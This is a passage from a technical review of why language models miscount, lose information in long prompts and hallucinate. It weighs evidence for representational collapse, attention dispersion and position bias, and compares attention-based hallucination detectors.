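The theorem does not cover the copying error it seems to explain. It implies that "1…10" and "1…100" become indistinguishable, but both end in zero, so confusing them would not change the answer. To answer "one", Gemini would have to confuse "1…10" with "1…11", and the theorem does not apply to that pair because the two sequences do not differ by a repeated last token.

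Pasten and colleagues proved a more general theorem that does cover this case. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if two prompts have the same length and the same last token (as when both end with the same question), and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's output probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$. In a long enough row, one changed digit is less than a fraction $\delta$ of the tokens, so if the model is confident about one row, it must give the same answer for the other.

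This theorem requires positional information to stay bounded, but does not require it to fade with distance. This matters because Pasten and colleagues consider such fading unrealistic in standard language models. Barbero and colleagues also acknowledge that the fading may not always occur with rotary encoding, the most common way to represent position in current models. They did find that representations converged under four different treatments of position, but the test used a single untrained layer.

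Neither theorem gives a length at which a particular model must fail. The fraction $\delta$ depends on the model, and the proof doesn't establish whether it corresponds to 300 tokens or 3 million. When Pasten and colleagues changed a single digit in their row of 190 zeros, no model changed its answer, but zero was a sensible continuation either way. They also asked models whether each of 100 Python functions contained a syntax error, once with a one-token mistake and once without. Llama 3 8B Instruct responded differently to the two versions in only 21% of the pairs. In the rest, it failed to react to a small change, but a model that is bad at spotting syntax errors would do the same.

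The measured distances don't establish that rounding causes the copying errors either. They approached the limit of precision at about 50 digits in Gemma 7B, whereas the errors began at about 300 digits in Gemini 1.5, a closed model. A proper test would use one open model and compare the length at which its two representations become identical with the length at which its answers go wrong. It would then run the same model in 32-bit precision. If the errors still began at the same length, rounding would not be responsible. Barbero and colleagues report neither comparison.

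The effect of the hint is also hard to reconcile with an unavoidable loss of information. The hint did not reveal the last digit, so if it helped Gemini find the zero, the zero must still have been accessible. Barbero and colleagues explain that the wording of a prompt changes the attention weights, and therefore the over-squashing bound. That is plausible, but it means the error depends on where the model attends rather than on a fixed limit of the architecture. Alternatively, the hint may have made "zero" a more likely guess, because there were only two possible digits and the hint said the answer might not be a one. Giving the same hint with a row that does end in a one would distinguish these possibilities.

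### Similar errors in very short prompts

If models make the same kinds of mistakes on a handful of tokens, collapse as inputs grow longer cannot fully explain them. Sato (2026) reports in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that GPT-5.2 could not determine whether the string 11000 has an even or odd number of ones.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, examined the internals of small models that miscounted the word "apple" repeated ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Every list was exactly ten tokens long, so tokenisation did not cause the errors. Venkatesh trained linear readouts to predict the count from the last token's representation. In Llama-3.2-1B, they explained more than 99% of the variance in the count from the first layer onwards, including at the layer where the wrong answer became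 dominant.

That wrong answer came from the feed-forward network in layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, a late layer, which produced an 8 for every list length from 8 to 15 that Venkatesh checked. Setting the network's output to zero changed the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words from 8 to 16, but never produced the correct count for ten words. Intervening worked better in the 3B model. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a similar network with its average over lists of different words, the answer for ten apples moved from 14 to 11, and the answer for eleven apples was correct.

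The readouts are weaker evidence than they seem because each additional apple also lengthens the prompt, so they may reflect the position of the last token instead of a count. Changing the repeated word gives clearer evidence. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but correctly answered 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. These lists are all equally long and repetitive, so representational collapse doesn't explain the difference, but a learned association between lists of repeated words and a particular number would.

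Venkatesh's results also complicate the explanation for why adding commas helps models count. Commas restored the correct count in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Llama-3.2-1B, and where they worked, the later layers stopped favouring the wrong answer. Separators can therefore fix a count for reasons unrelated to the distance between two prompts' representations. Barbero and colleagues showed that commas increase that distance, but not that the increase prevents errors.

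Gemini may also have trouble with the last digit because it is poor at locating items by position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested models on short lists of letters and words. Qwen3.5-9B correctly identified the *n*th item of a 20-item list 84% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16% of the time when counting from the end. The same model had no difficulty giving a list's length. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters in 27% of trials.

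After light fine-tuning on positional questions, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at indexing Python lists from the end rose from 17% to 71% on a separate test. The architecture had not changed, so most of the original weakness must have been learned. Gemini was asked about the last digit, which may be easier than the second-to-last, but the results show that an accuracy gap between the two ends of a list does not require hundreds of tokens.

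### Counting in newer models

In the largest test so far, Dai and Fan (2026, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*) asked 205 models without access to tools to count rows of identical items, usually the letter "a" separated by commas. They lengthened the row by one item at a time and defined a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which no more than half of its answers were exact. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627.

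| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41 | 51 |

Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The larger gaps show that newer models are not always better. Across all the models, the median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those from 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can accept, grew about eighty-fold.

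Several of these results fit poorly with representational collapse as the main cause. The failures occurred even though every item had a separator. Changing that separator from a comma to a section sign (§) cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19. Tokenisation explains little of this, since the number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the variation within models. In six open-weight models, counting a letter scattered among other letters was harder than counting a uniform row, even though Gemma's representations had merged sooner for uniform text.

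If a model can no longer distinguish $n$ items from $n+1$, the last digit of its answer should be the first to go wrong. Errors of one to five items were common across models, as this predicts. But in one test, when Gemini 3.7 Flash counted beyond its capacity, most of its answers had the correct last digit, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. This model reasons before answering, so it may have lost the hundred in its written working.

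Dai and Fan also measured how well the count could be read from the internal vectors of the six open-weight models. Up to each model's capacity, a linear readout recovered the count at every layer they examined, most accurately in early layers. Beyond that length, no layer gave the exact count. The readout in the earliest layer still rose with the true number, but much more slowly, while the readout in the last layer fell. Some of the information may therefore fade in long rows, as the collapse theory predicts, although a failed linear readout cannot prove that it is gone. But the later layers clearly add errors too. Representational collapse could set an upper limit on counting, but models seem to fail for other reasons well before they reach it.

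Step-by-step reasoning does not help with this task on average. In 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help little when all the items are identical, because the model cannot tell which item a note refers to. Notes work better when the items are distinct. In Zhang and colleagues' positional tests, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy from 63% to 94%.

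Tools are the obvious solution, since a one-line program can count a million letters, but the program has to receive the right text. When Dai and Fan had two models copy a row into a tool call, both reproduced it exactly up to a few hundred items and then made mistakes. A program can avoid this problem by reading the original file instead of the model's copy.

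## Losing track of information in long prompts

To answer the question about the contract, a model has to find one clause among thousands of other tokens. Attention weights sum to 1, so every other token takes some weight away from that clause. Attention therefore tends to spread out as the prompt grows, an effect called dispersion. Dispersion doesn't require repetitive text, unlike the copying errors in the previous section, so it could affect any long document.

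### How length dilutes attention

Suppose one token's attention score is higher than all the others by a lead of $\Delta$, and the others are tied. Among $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$A = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

If a token's attention score before softmax is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets about 148 times as much weight as any other single token. But a long prompt has far more than 148 other tokens, so together they can get more weight than it does.

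| Tokens in the prompt | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |

The lead needed for half the weight is $\log(n-1)$, which grows slowly with $n$. But if the lead stays fixed, the weight eventually falls in proportion to $1/n$.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that this must eventually happen in every softmax head that attends to the whole prompt. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors lie within fixed bounds. Averaging them keeps them within those bounds, and a feed-forward network turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs. The attention scores are therefore bounded, however long the prompt. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token's weight in a prompt of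 $n$ tokens can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$.

"Eventually" can mean after millions of tokens. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found that the spread between a head's highest and lowest attention scores averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B. A head with that spread can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one token in the file. But the widest spread was 14.8, and a head with that spread could keep half its attention on one token among 2.6 million if all the others had the lowest score. In Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.7, which sets no practical limit. The average over heads is therefore a poor guide to the few heads that might retrieve the clause.

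They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report its class. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. The head's attention spread out as the sets grew. Sharpening it automatically when it became too diffuse raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%.

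Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found a reason why sharpening may help so little. Setting a trained network's temperature to zero makes dispersion impossible, because the highest-scoring item gets all the weight. At this setting, Mohsenvand's networks were still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items in the same task, because they had learned slightly different scores for different classes of item. These differences were a few thousandths of the full range, too small to matter among 16 items but large enough to reorder the top few among thousands.

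On another task, based on the card game SET, setting the temperature to zero raised accuracy from 72.0% to 99.8%. The problem in this task was dispersion, while in the first task the scores were wrong. Both experiments used small, specialised networks, but sharpening the attention of a trained language model could distinguish the same two causes.

### Scaling attention with length

An obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the prompt. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, worked out how fast it should grow in a simplified layer. The query, key and value matrices leave each token unchanged, there is no causal mask, and every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity $\rho$. The score between two tokens is their similarity times

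$$\beta_n = \gamma \log n$$

A token's similarity to itself is 1, so its attention score for itself is higher than its score for each other token by $\gamma(1-\rho)\log n$. At the critical value $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$, this gap equals $\log n$, and about half of each token's attention goes to itself.

The table shows the case $\rho = 0.5$, for which the critical value is 2. The last two columns give the similarity between tokens after one layer, in the limit of very long prompts. The skip connection adds an old representation of length 1.

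| $\gamma$ | Weight on itself, 1,000 tokens | Weight on itself, 100,000 tokens | Similarity, no skip connection | Similarity, skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 96.9% | 99.7% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Below the critical value, every token receives nearly the same average, and without a skip connection a single layer makes all tokens alike. The gradients through attention also vanish. At the critical value, tokens still become more alike, but less than below it. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention no longer moves information between tokens. If some pairs of tokens are more similar than others, there can be an intermediate range where each token attends to a few close matches, which is closer to what a useful head does.

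This model links dispersion directly to oversmoothing, as Nait Saada and colleagues had done for untrained heads. However, it represents retrieval poorly because each token's attention only has to find that same token. Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on random vectors in a single layer, not on trained language models.

The $\log n$ rate also depends on an assumption about the scores. Chen and colleagues assume that the gaps between the top scores stay the same size as $n$ grows. Giorlandino and Goldt instead treat the scores as random draws from a bell curve. The largest of $n$ such draws grows with $n$, so less scaling is needed, and they get $\sqrt{\log n}$. To choose between the two rates for a particular model, we would have to measure how the gaps between the top scores change with length in its trained heads.

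Several systems already scale attention with text length $n$. Chen and colleagues list a factor proportional to $\log n$ for Alibaba's Qwen models and two research designs, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, and $(\log n)^2$ for YaRN, a method that lets models handle longer text. Their theory supports logarithmic scaling, but they did not measure whether it helps these systems find information.

Scaling can maintain a token's weight if its lead is large enough, but only slows the fall in weight if the lead is too small. Between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, $\log n$ grows by two thirds, so a factor proportional to $\log n$ raises a lead of 6.9 to 11.5 and keeps the token's weight at half. It raises a lead of 5 to 8.3, but the token's weight still falls from 12.9% to 4.0%, compared with 0.15% without scaling. If the wrong token has the highest score, scaling gives that token even more weight.

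Another approach is to give low-scoring tokens no weight at all. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that α-entmax, a replacement for softmax, can do this. If $k$ tokens share the top score and lead the rest by enough, each keeps a weight of $1/k$ however many other tokens there are. Attending only to the $k$ highest-scoring tokens has a similar effect. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that this caps the entropy of attention at $\log k$, whereas softmax entropy grows like $\log n$.

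Preventing dispersion does not guarantee success, though. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) tested such a design on finding a number hidden in irrelevant text. It succeeded in 15 of 100 trials at 4,000 tokens, while softmax succeeded in 6. It also beat softmax at only 500 tokens with two hidden numbers, 72% to 48%, so its advantage may not come only from resisting dispersion.

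### Finding one document among thousands

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of attention during a long-context failure. The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. Tokens in each document could attend only to that document, and position numbers restarted with each one, so adding documents did not increase the difference in position numbers between the query and the right document.

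For comparison, they trained a conventional search system from the same base model. This system turns each document into one vector and compares that vector with the query. No softmax divides attention among the documents, so dispersion across the collection cannot affect the system. The table gives results on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The second column gives the size of the right document's contribution to the attention output at layer 19, relative to that of the whole output.

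| Documents | Relative contribution | Correct, standard attention | Correct, attention scaled by log of collection size | Correct, separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 33.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 16.5% | 20.2% |

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dispersion, and the evidence for this at 10,000 documents is good. The attention output was still 64% as large as with 500 documents, but almost none of it came from the right document. Scaling attention closed most of the gap with the conventional system.

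But dispersion cannot explain the whole decline, as the third and last columns show. When the collection grew from 500 to 1,000 documents, both systems' accuracy fell to 75.2%. The simplest explanation is that the larger collection contained more documents that resembled the right one. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the conventional system found the right document 79.5% of the time among 10,000 documents. The language model's accuracy fell to 0.5%, and scaling raised it to 56.8%, so dispersion probably accounts for much more of the loss there.

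Google's Gemini-3-flash, which was not trained for this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO. Gollapudi and colleagues count this as the same collapse. They may be right, but the conventional system reached only 20.2% on that collection, so most of Gemini's decline could be because the search was harder.

The scaling result has limits too. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a separate model with scaling instead of adding scaling to the finished one, so the two models may differ in other ways. Even with scaling, the right document received only 1.9% of the attention at layer 19, up from 0.18%. A model can evidently use a document that gets little attention, so a low share does not by itself predict a wrong answer.

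Attention scores also became less accurate. With 500 documents, at least one head at layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of queries. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so dispersion within that layer could not have caused the drop. Having more competing documents makes it harder to rank first, but it doesn't explain why the right document's own score also fell. The document's keys do not depend on the rest of the collection, so the query must have changed. Dispersion in earlier layers could be responsible, because each of those layers adds a more diluted average to the query's representation.

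Because each document attends only to itself, its token representations are the same in a collection of 500 documents as in one of 10,000, so they cannot become more alike as the collection grows. Dispersion can therefore make a model lose track of information without any oversmoothing among the tokens that hold it.

### Errors that reasoning does not fix

In *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 models had to find a single bug in up to 10,000 lines of code or an error in a log of up to 500 bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs grew. Reasoning before answering helped with short inputs but made little difference with the longest ones.

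Bansal and colleagues attribute this to reasoning tokens getting information from the document through the same attention layers. They proved for a single layer that a token cannot pick up more of the target's information than its attention to the target allows. Reasoning can still help if one of its tokens attends strongly to the target, because later tokens can then get the information from that token.

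They then adapted the model to each long prompt by training only its query matrices for a few steps, leaving the stored keys and values unchanged. For Qwen3-4B, this raised average scores by 12.6 points on LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on ZeroScrolls, two collections of long-document tasks. The training also kept more attention on the target in the bug and transaction tests. Summaries improved less than answers that depended on finding particular passages, as we would expect if the gain came from better retrieval. But training on a document could help in other ways, such as adapting the model to the document's length. Training the queries on an unrelated document of the same length would help separate these effects.

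### Errors without competing tokens

The best evidence against dispersion as a complete explanation comes from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, put filler between them, and prevented the model from attending to the filler. Accuracy still fell in every task, even though the filler only increased the distance between the evidence and the question.

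| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax total, so they cannot have diluted attention. Du and colleagues suspect that the models saw too few examples of such distances in training. But masking is also unlike anything in training. In the programming task, Llama's score fell by 50 points with masked tokens and by 19.4 with the same number of visible spaces. Some of the drop may come from the gap in the text rather than from distance.

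Other versions of the experiment avoid that problem. When Du and colleagues put up to 30,000 spaces before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance from the evidence can't explain this drop, but dispersion might, because the spaces could attract some attention.

With ordinary essays as filler, Llama could recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2 points lower than without filler. The model could usually copy the information it needed, but often failed to use it when answering directly.

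Some models don't have this weakness. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly with 30,000 spaces in the prompt, while Llama's accuracy fell by 48 points. Llama and Mistral are also small models from 2024, so newer models may handle these lengths better.

Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They had Mistral recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only that text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt removes both the distance and the competing tokens, so the result doesn't show which of the two had lowered accuracy.

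### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models often use information better when it is near the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. Dispersion does not predict this, because moving the notice period from page 1 to page 20 does not change the number of tokens or, in the simple formula, how far the clause's score exceeds the others.

Over-squashing does predict an effect of position. In the five-token example from the previous section, the sums over routes with skip connections already form a U shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the same pattern from the causal mask and skip connections for deep, untrained networks without positional encoding. The derivation assumes even attention, but attention in many trained heads is far from even.

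Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add positional encoding to the analysis and find that it competes with the mask and the skip connections, often producing a U-shaped position bias. However, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) states that its theory does not prove that causal masks and skip connections always produce this pattern.

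Training can produce the same U-shaped pattern. According to *Lost in the Middle* (2025), models trained to recall information from a whole sequence favoured its beginning, while those trained on tasks that mostly needed recent information favoured its end. Training on both kinds of task produced the U shape. On this account, the bias is an adaptation to the training data, and the information in the middle is not lost. Architecture still mattered, because attention sinks and left-to-right processing strengthened the preference for early tokens.

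### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions, although several may be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Dispersion | Sharpening attention in the finished model restores correct answers, as does masking irrelevant tokens |
| Causal mask or positional encoding | Accuracy changes when the needed passage moves and the prompt's length stays the same |
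| Few long training examples | Errors remain when irrelevant tokens are masked, but training on longer texts reduces them |
| Failure of particular heads | Restoring the output of a few heads from a successful run corrects the answer |
| Interference from similar text | A few similar passages do more harm than many unrelated ones |

Dispersion and interference are the hardest to separate, because similar text also takes up attention. If the right token's attention score is 10 higher than the scores of 1,000 unrelated tokens, it gets 95.7% of the weight. Adding one similar token that scores only 1 lower than the right token cuts this to 70.8%, and adding ten cuts it to 21.2%. A few similar clauses in a contract can therefore dilute attention more than dozens of pages of unrelated text. We can call this dispersion as long as the right token still has the highest score. Once a similar token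 scores higher, sharpening attention would make the error worse.

A good test would compare correct and incorrect answers to prompts of the same length, looking at the attention heads that normally retrieve the needed passage. When an answer is wrong, dispersion is the likely cause if the needed passage has the highest attention score but little weight. If another passage has the highest score, the cause is interference or inaccurate scoring. If the needed passage receives as much weight as it does in successful runs, the error must arise elsewhere. Measuring token similarity on the same prompts would show whether oversmoothing also helps explain the errors.

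Existing studies come close to this test but do not run it. Gollapudi and colleagues measured attention and accuracy on the same task, as did Bansal and colleagues on their bug and transaction tests. Both report that attention to the target falls along with accuracy as the input grows, but neither compares right and wrong answers at a fixed length or measures token similarity. Their averages therefore fail the second of our four tests, because any two quantities that fall with length will appear related.

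## Made-up answers and the attention signals that accompany them

Unlike the long-context studies, research on hallucination detectors compares a model's right and wrong answers to find an internal measurement that differs between them. If collapse explains made-up answers, a measure of collapse should differ between the two groups and predict errors better than answer length does.

Most of these detectors measure attention, not the similarity between tokens. To see what they compute, take one attention head and a text of three tokens:

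$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second token, for example, gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself.

### How much tokens attend to themselves

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, introduced the AttentionScore, which uses only the diagonal of this matrix. For a layer with $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, it is

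$$\text{AttentionScore} = \frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\log A^{(h)}_{ii}$$

In the example, the diagonal entries are 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their logarithms are 0, −1.61 and −2.30, which average to a score of −1.30. Sriramanan and colleagues derive the score from the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. The causal mask puts zeros above the diagonal, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries.

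The detector flags a text when its score is high, which means that its tokens attend more to themselves and take in less from other tokens. If false text has higher scores, its tokens mix less than those in true text, which is the opposite of what an oversmoothing explanation requires.

The AttentionScore's accuracy varies widely between layers and datasets. On passages that people had checked for errors, it reached an AUROC of 0.72 with attention from layer 21 of Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.53 for perplexity. On news summaries, it reached only 0.54 for those written by Llama-2-7B and 0.64 for those written by GPT-4. On passages into which GPT-3 had inserted errors, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions did better than the AttentionScore.

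The score also depends on text length, even though Sriramanan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens to remove this dependence. Later tokens have more tokens to attend to, which leaves less attention for themselves. If every token spread its attention evenly, a text of 10 tokens would score −1.51 and one of 100 tokens would score −3.64.

### Looking back at the context

Lookback Lens deals with a narrower problem, in which the correct facts are in the prompt and the model still gets them wrong. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the attention that a new token gives to the context with the attention it gives to the answer so far. For each head,

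$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

where each $\bar{A}$ is the average weight per token. They average each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and feed the results for all heads into logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per input.

This measure also depends on length, because it averages attention per token. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a contract of 1,000 tokens and 20% to its own answer. The ratio is 0.07 after 20 tokens of answer and 0.29 after 100, although the head's attention is still split 80/20. And if the context starts with an attention sink, attention to that sink counts as attention to the context, even when the head is idle.

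Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama-2-7B's summaries and answers to questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the false passages. For passages with known boundaries, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions and 0.89 on summaries. Training on one task and testing on the other lowered this to between 0.82 and 0.85. When the classifier scored every run of eight tokens instead, AUROC was about 0.86 within a task and 0.66 across tasks. A classifier that used the token representations from layer 28 did about as well on passages with known boundaries, so the information is not unique to attention.

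They also used the detector to choose the best of eight candidate continuations at each step, which raised the share of correct summaries on a news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. A separate model that only read the text did about as well, at 59.0%, but was trained on far more data. Neither method changed how the summarising model's attention worked, so the gain shows that the detector can rank candidates, but not that attending less to the context causes the errors.

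A detector like this is also specific to the model it was trained on. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same false token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between heads in matching positions was only 0.04. Chuang and colleagues applied their classifier to the larger Llama-2-13B by fitting a map between the two models' heads. Its AUROC on summaries was 0.74, compared with 0.84 for a classifier trained directly on the larger model.

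Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead trained a network that ignores the order of the heads, and it beat other detectors on models it was not trained on. This suggests that different models share some attention pattern that accompanies errors. However, the network also receives the model's token probabilities, which predict errors on their own, so attention may explain only part of its performance.

### What the Laplacian eigenvalues measure

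Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, started from an idea closer to over-squashing. They suspected that hallucinations arise when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens. Graph theorists look for bottlenecks with the Laplacian, a matrix whose eigenvalues describe how well connected a graph is. For an attention head, the paper defines it as

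$$L = D - A, \qquad D_{ii} = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1}A_{ui}$$

We count positions from 0, so $T-i$ tokens can attend to token $i$, including token $i$ itself. $D$ is diagonal, and $D_{ii}$ is the average attention that token $i$ receives from those tokens.

For the three-token example, the first column of $A$ adds up to 2.4 over three tokens, which gives an average of 0.8. The second adds up to 0.5 over two tokens, or 0.25 on average, and the third contains only the last token's 0.1 for itself. The Laplacian is therefore

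$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8-1 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0.25-0.2 & 0 \\ -0.6 & -0.3 & 0.1-0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0.05 & 0 \\ -0.6 & -0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $\det(L-\lambda I) = 0$. Everything above the diagonal is zero, so this determinant is again a product of diagonal entries:

$$(-0.2-\lambda)(0.05-\lambda)(0-\lambda) = 0$$

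The eigenvalues are −0.2, 0.05 and 0, which we could have read straight off the diagonal. The same holds for any head with a causal mask:

$$\lambda_i = D_{ii} - A_{ii}$$

Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. Binkowski and colleagues point out that this makes an eigendecomposition unnecessary.

The identity also undermines the original motivation. In a graph whose links run both ways, the Laplacian's eigenvalues depend on how all the links fit together. Here they depend only on column averages and the diagonal, which we can get by adding up attention weights. Two heads can pass information along quite different routes and still have the same eigenvalues, so these eigenvalues cannot locate a bottleneck.

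The last token's eigenvalue is always zero because no other token can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is the average attention it receives minus 1, which is never positive. In the example, the first token receives by far the most attention but has the lowest eigenvalue. Since the detector keeps only the largest eigenvalues of each head, it will often leave out the main attention sink.

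The method still predicted made-up answers well. Binkowski and colleagues took up to 100 eigenvalues from every head, compressed them to 512 numbers and trained a logistic regression on them. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B to six sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. AttentionScore, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.59.

Training accounts for much of that gap. When Binkowski and colleagues gave a classifier the same diagonal logarithms separately for each head, instead of one overall average, AUROC rose to between 0.75 and 0.84. In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) used the Laplacian eigenvalues without labelled examples, measuring how much they shifted when the model answered again at other temperatures. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.74, depending on the model and settings. Attention carries information about errors, but no measure of it seems to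 be consistently higher or lower for false answers, so a classifier has to learn which heads matter and whether higher or lower values in each indicate an error.

### SinkProbe

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tests attention sinks most directly. Its detector, SinkProbe, drops the subtraction and uses only the average attention each token receives, $D_{ii}$, which the paper calls the sink score. In the three-token example, the scores are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. SinkProbe sorts the scores within each head, keeps the $k$ largest, and feeds those from all heads into a logistic regression.

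They tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, five covering factual questions and two covering maths problems. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, except on the school maths set, where a program checked the result. They discarded responses that ran too long or gave no clear answer, which removed a fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's responses on one dataset. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing.

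SinkProbe came first in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from about 0.76 to 0.90. The table gives some results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models.

| Detector | Trivia questions | Search questions | Common misconceptions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | 0.659 | 0.666 | 0.678 | 0.712 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.860 | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.804 |
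| Lookback Lens | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
| SinkProbe | 0.878 | 0.787 | 0.821 | 0.811 |

The three trained detectors perform similarly. When SinkProbe won, its lead over the next method was usually about 1%, which in most cases was less than the typical variation between the five test groups. Binkowski and colleagues also report each result for whichever $k$ scored best, which helps the methods that have a $k$ to choose. The detectors' ranking therefore matters less than the fact that all three do much better than chance.

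Within one model, these attention scores differ between right and wrong answers, whereas the compression valley probably doesn't, since it looks much the same on every input. But attention patterns don't measure token similarity, so this only partly answers the question about collapse. The paper also compares SinkProbe only with other attention detectors, not with answer length or a classifier trained on token representations, so we can't tell whether attention adds any information beyond those two.

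Text length is a plausible explanation here. SinkProbe produces the same number of features for every text, but their values change with length. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first token's sink score would be 0.29 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 in one of 100. Scores near the end of a text are also averages over very few tokens. The last token's score is its attention to itself, so it can rank as a "sink" without any other token attending to it.

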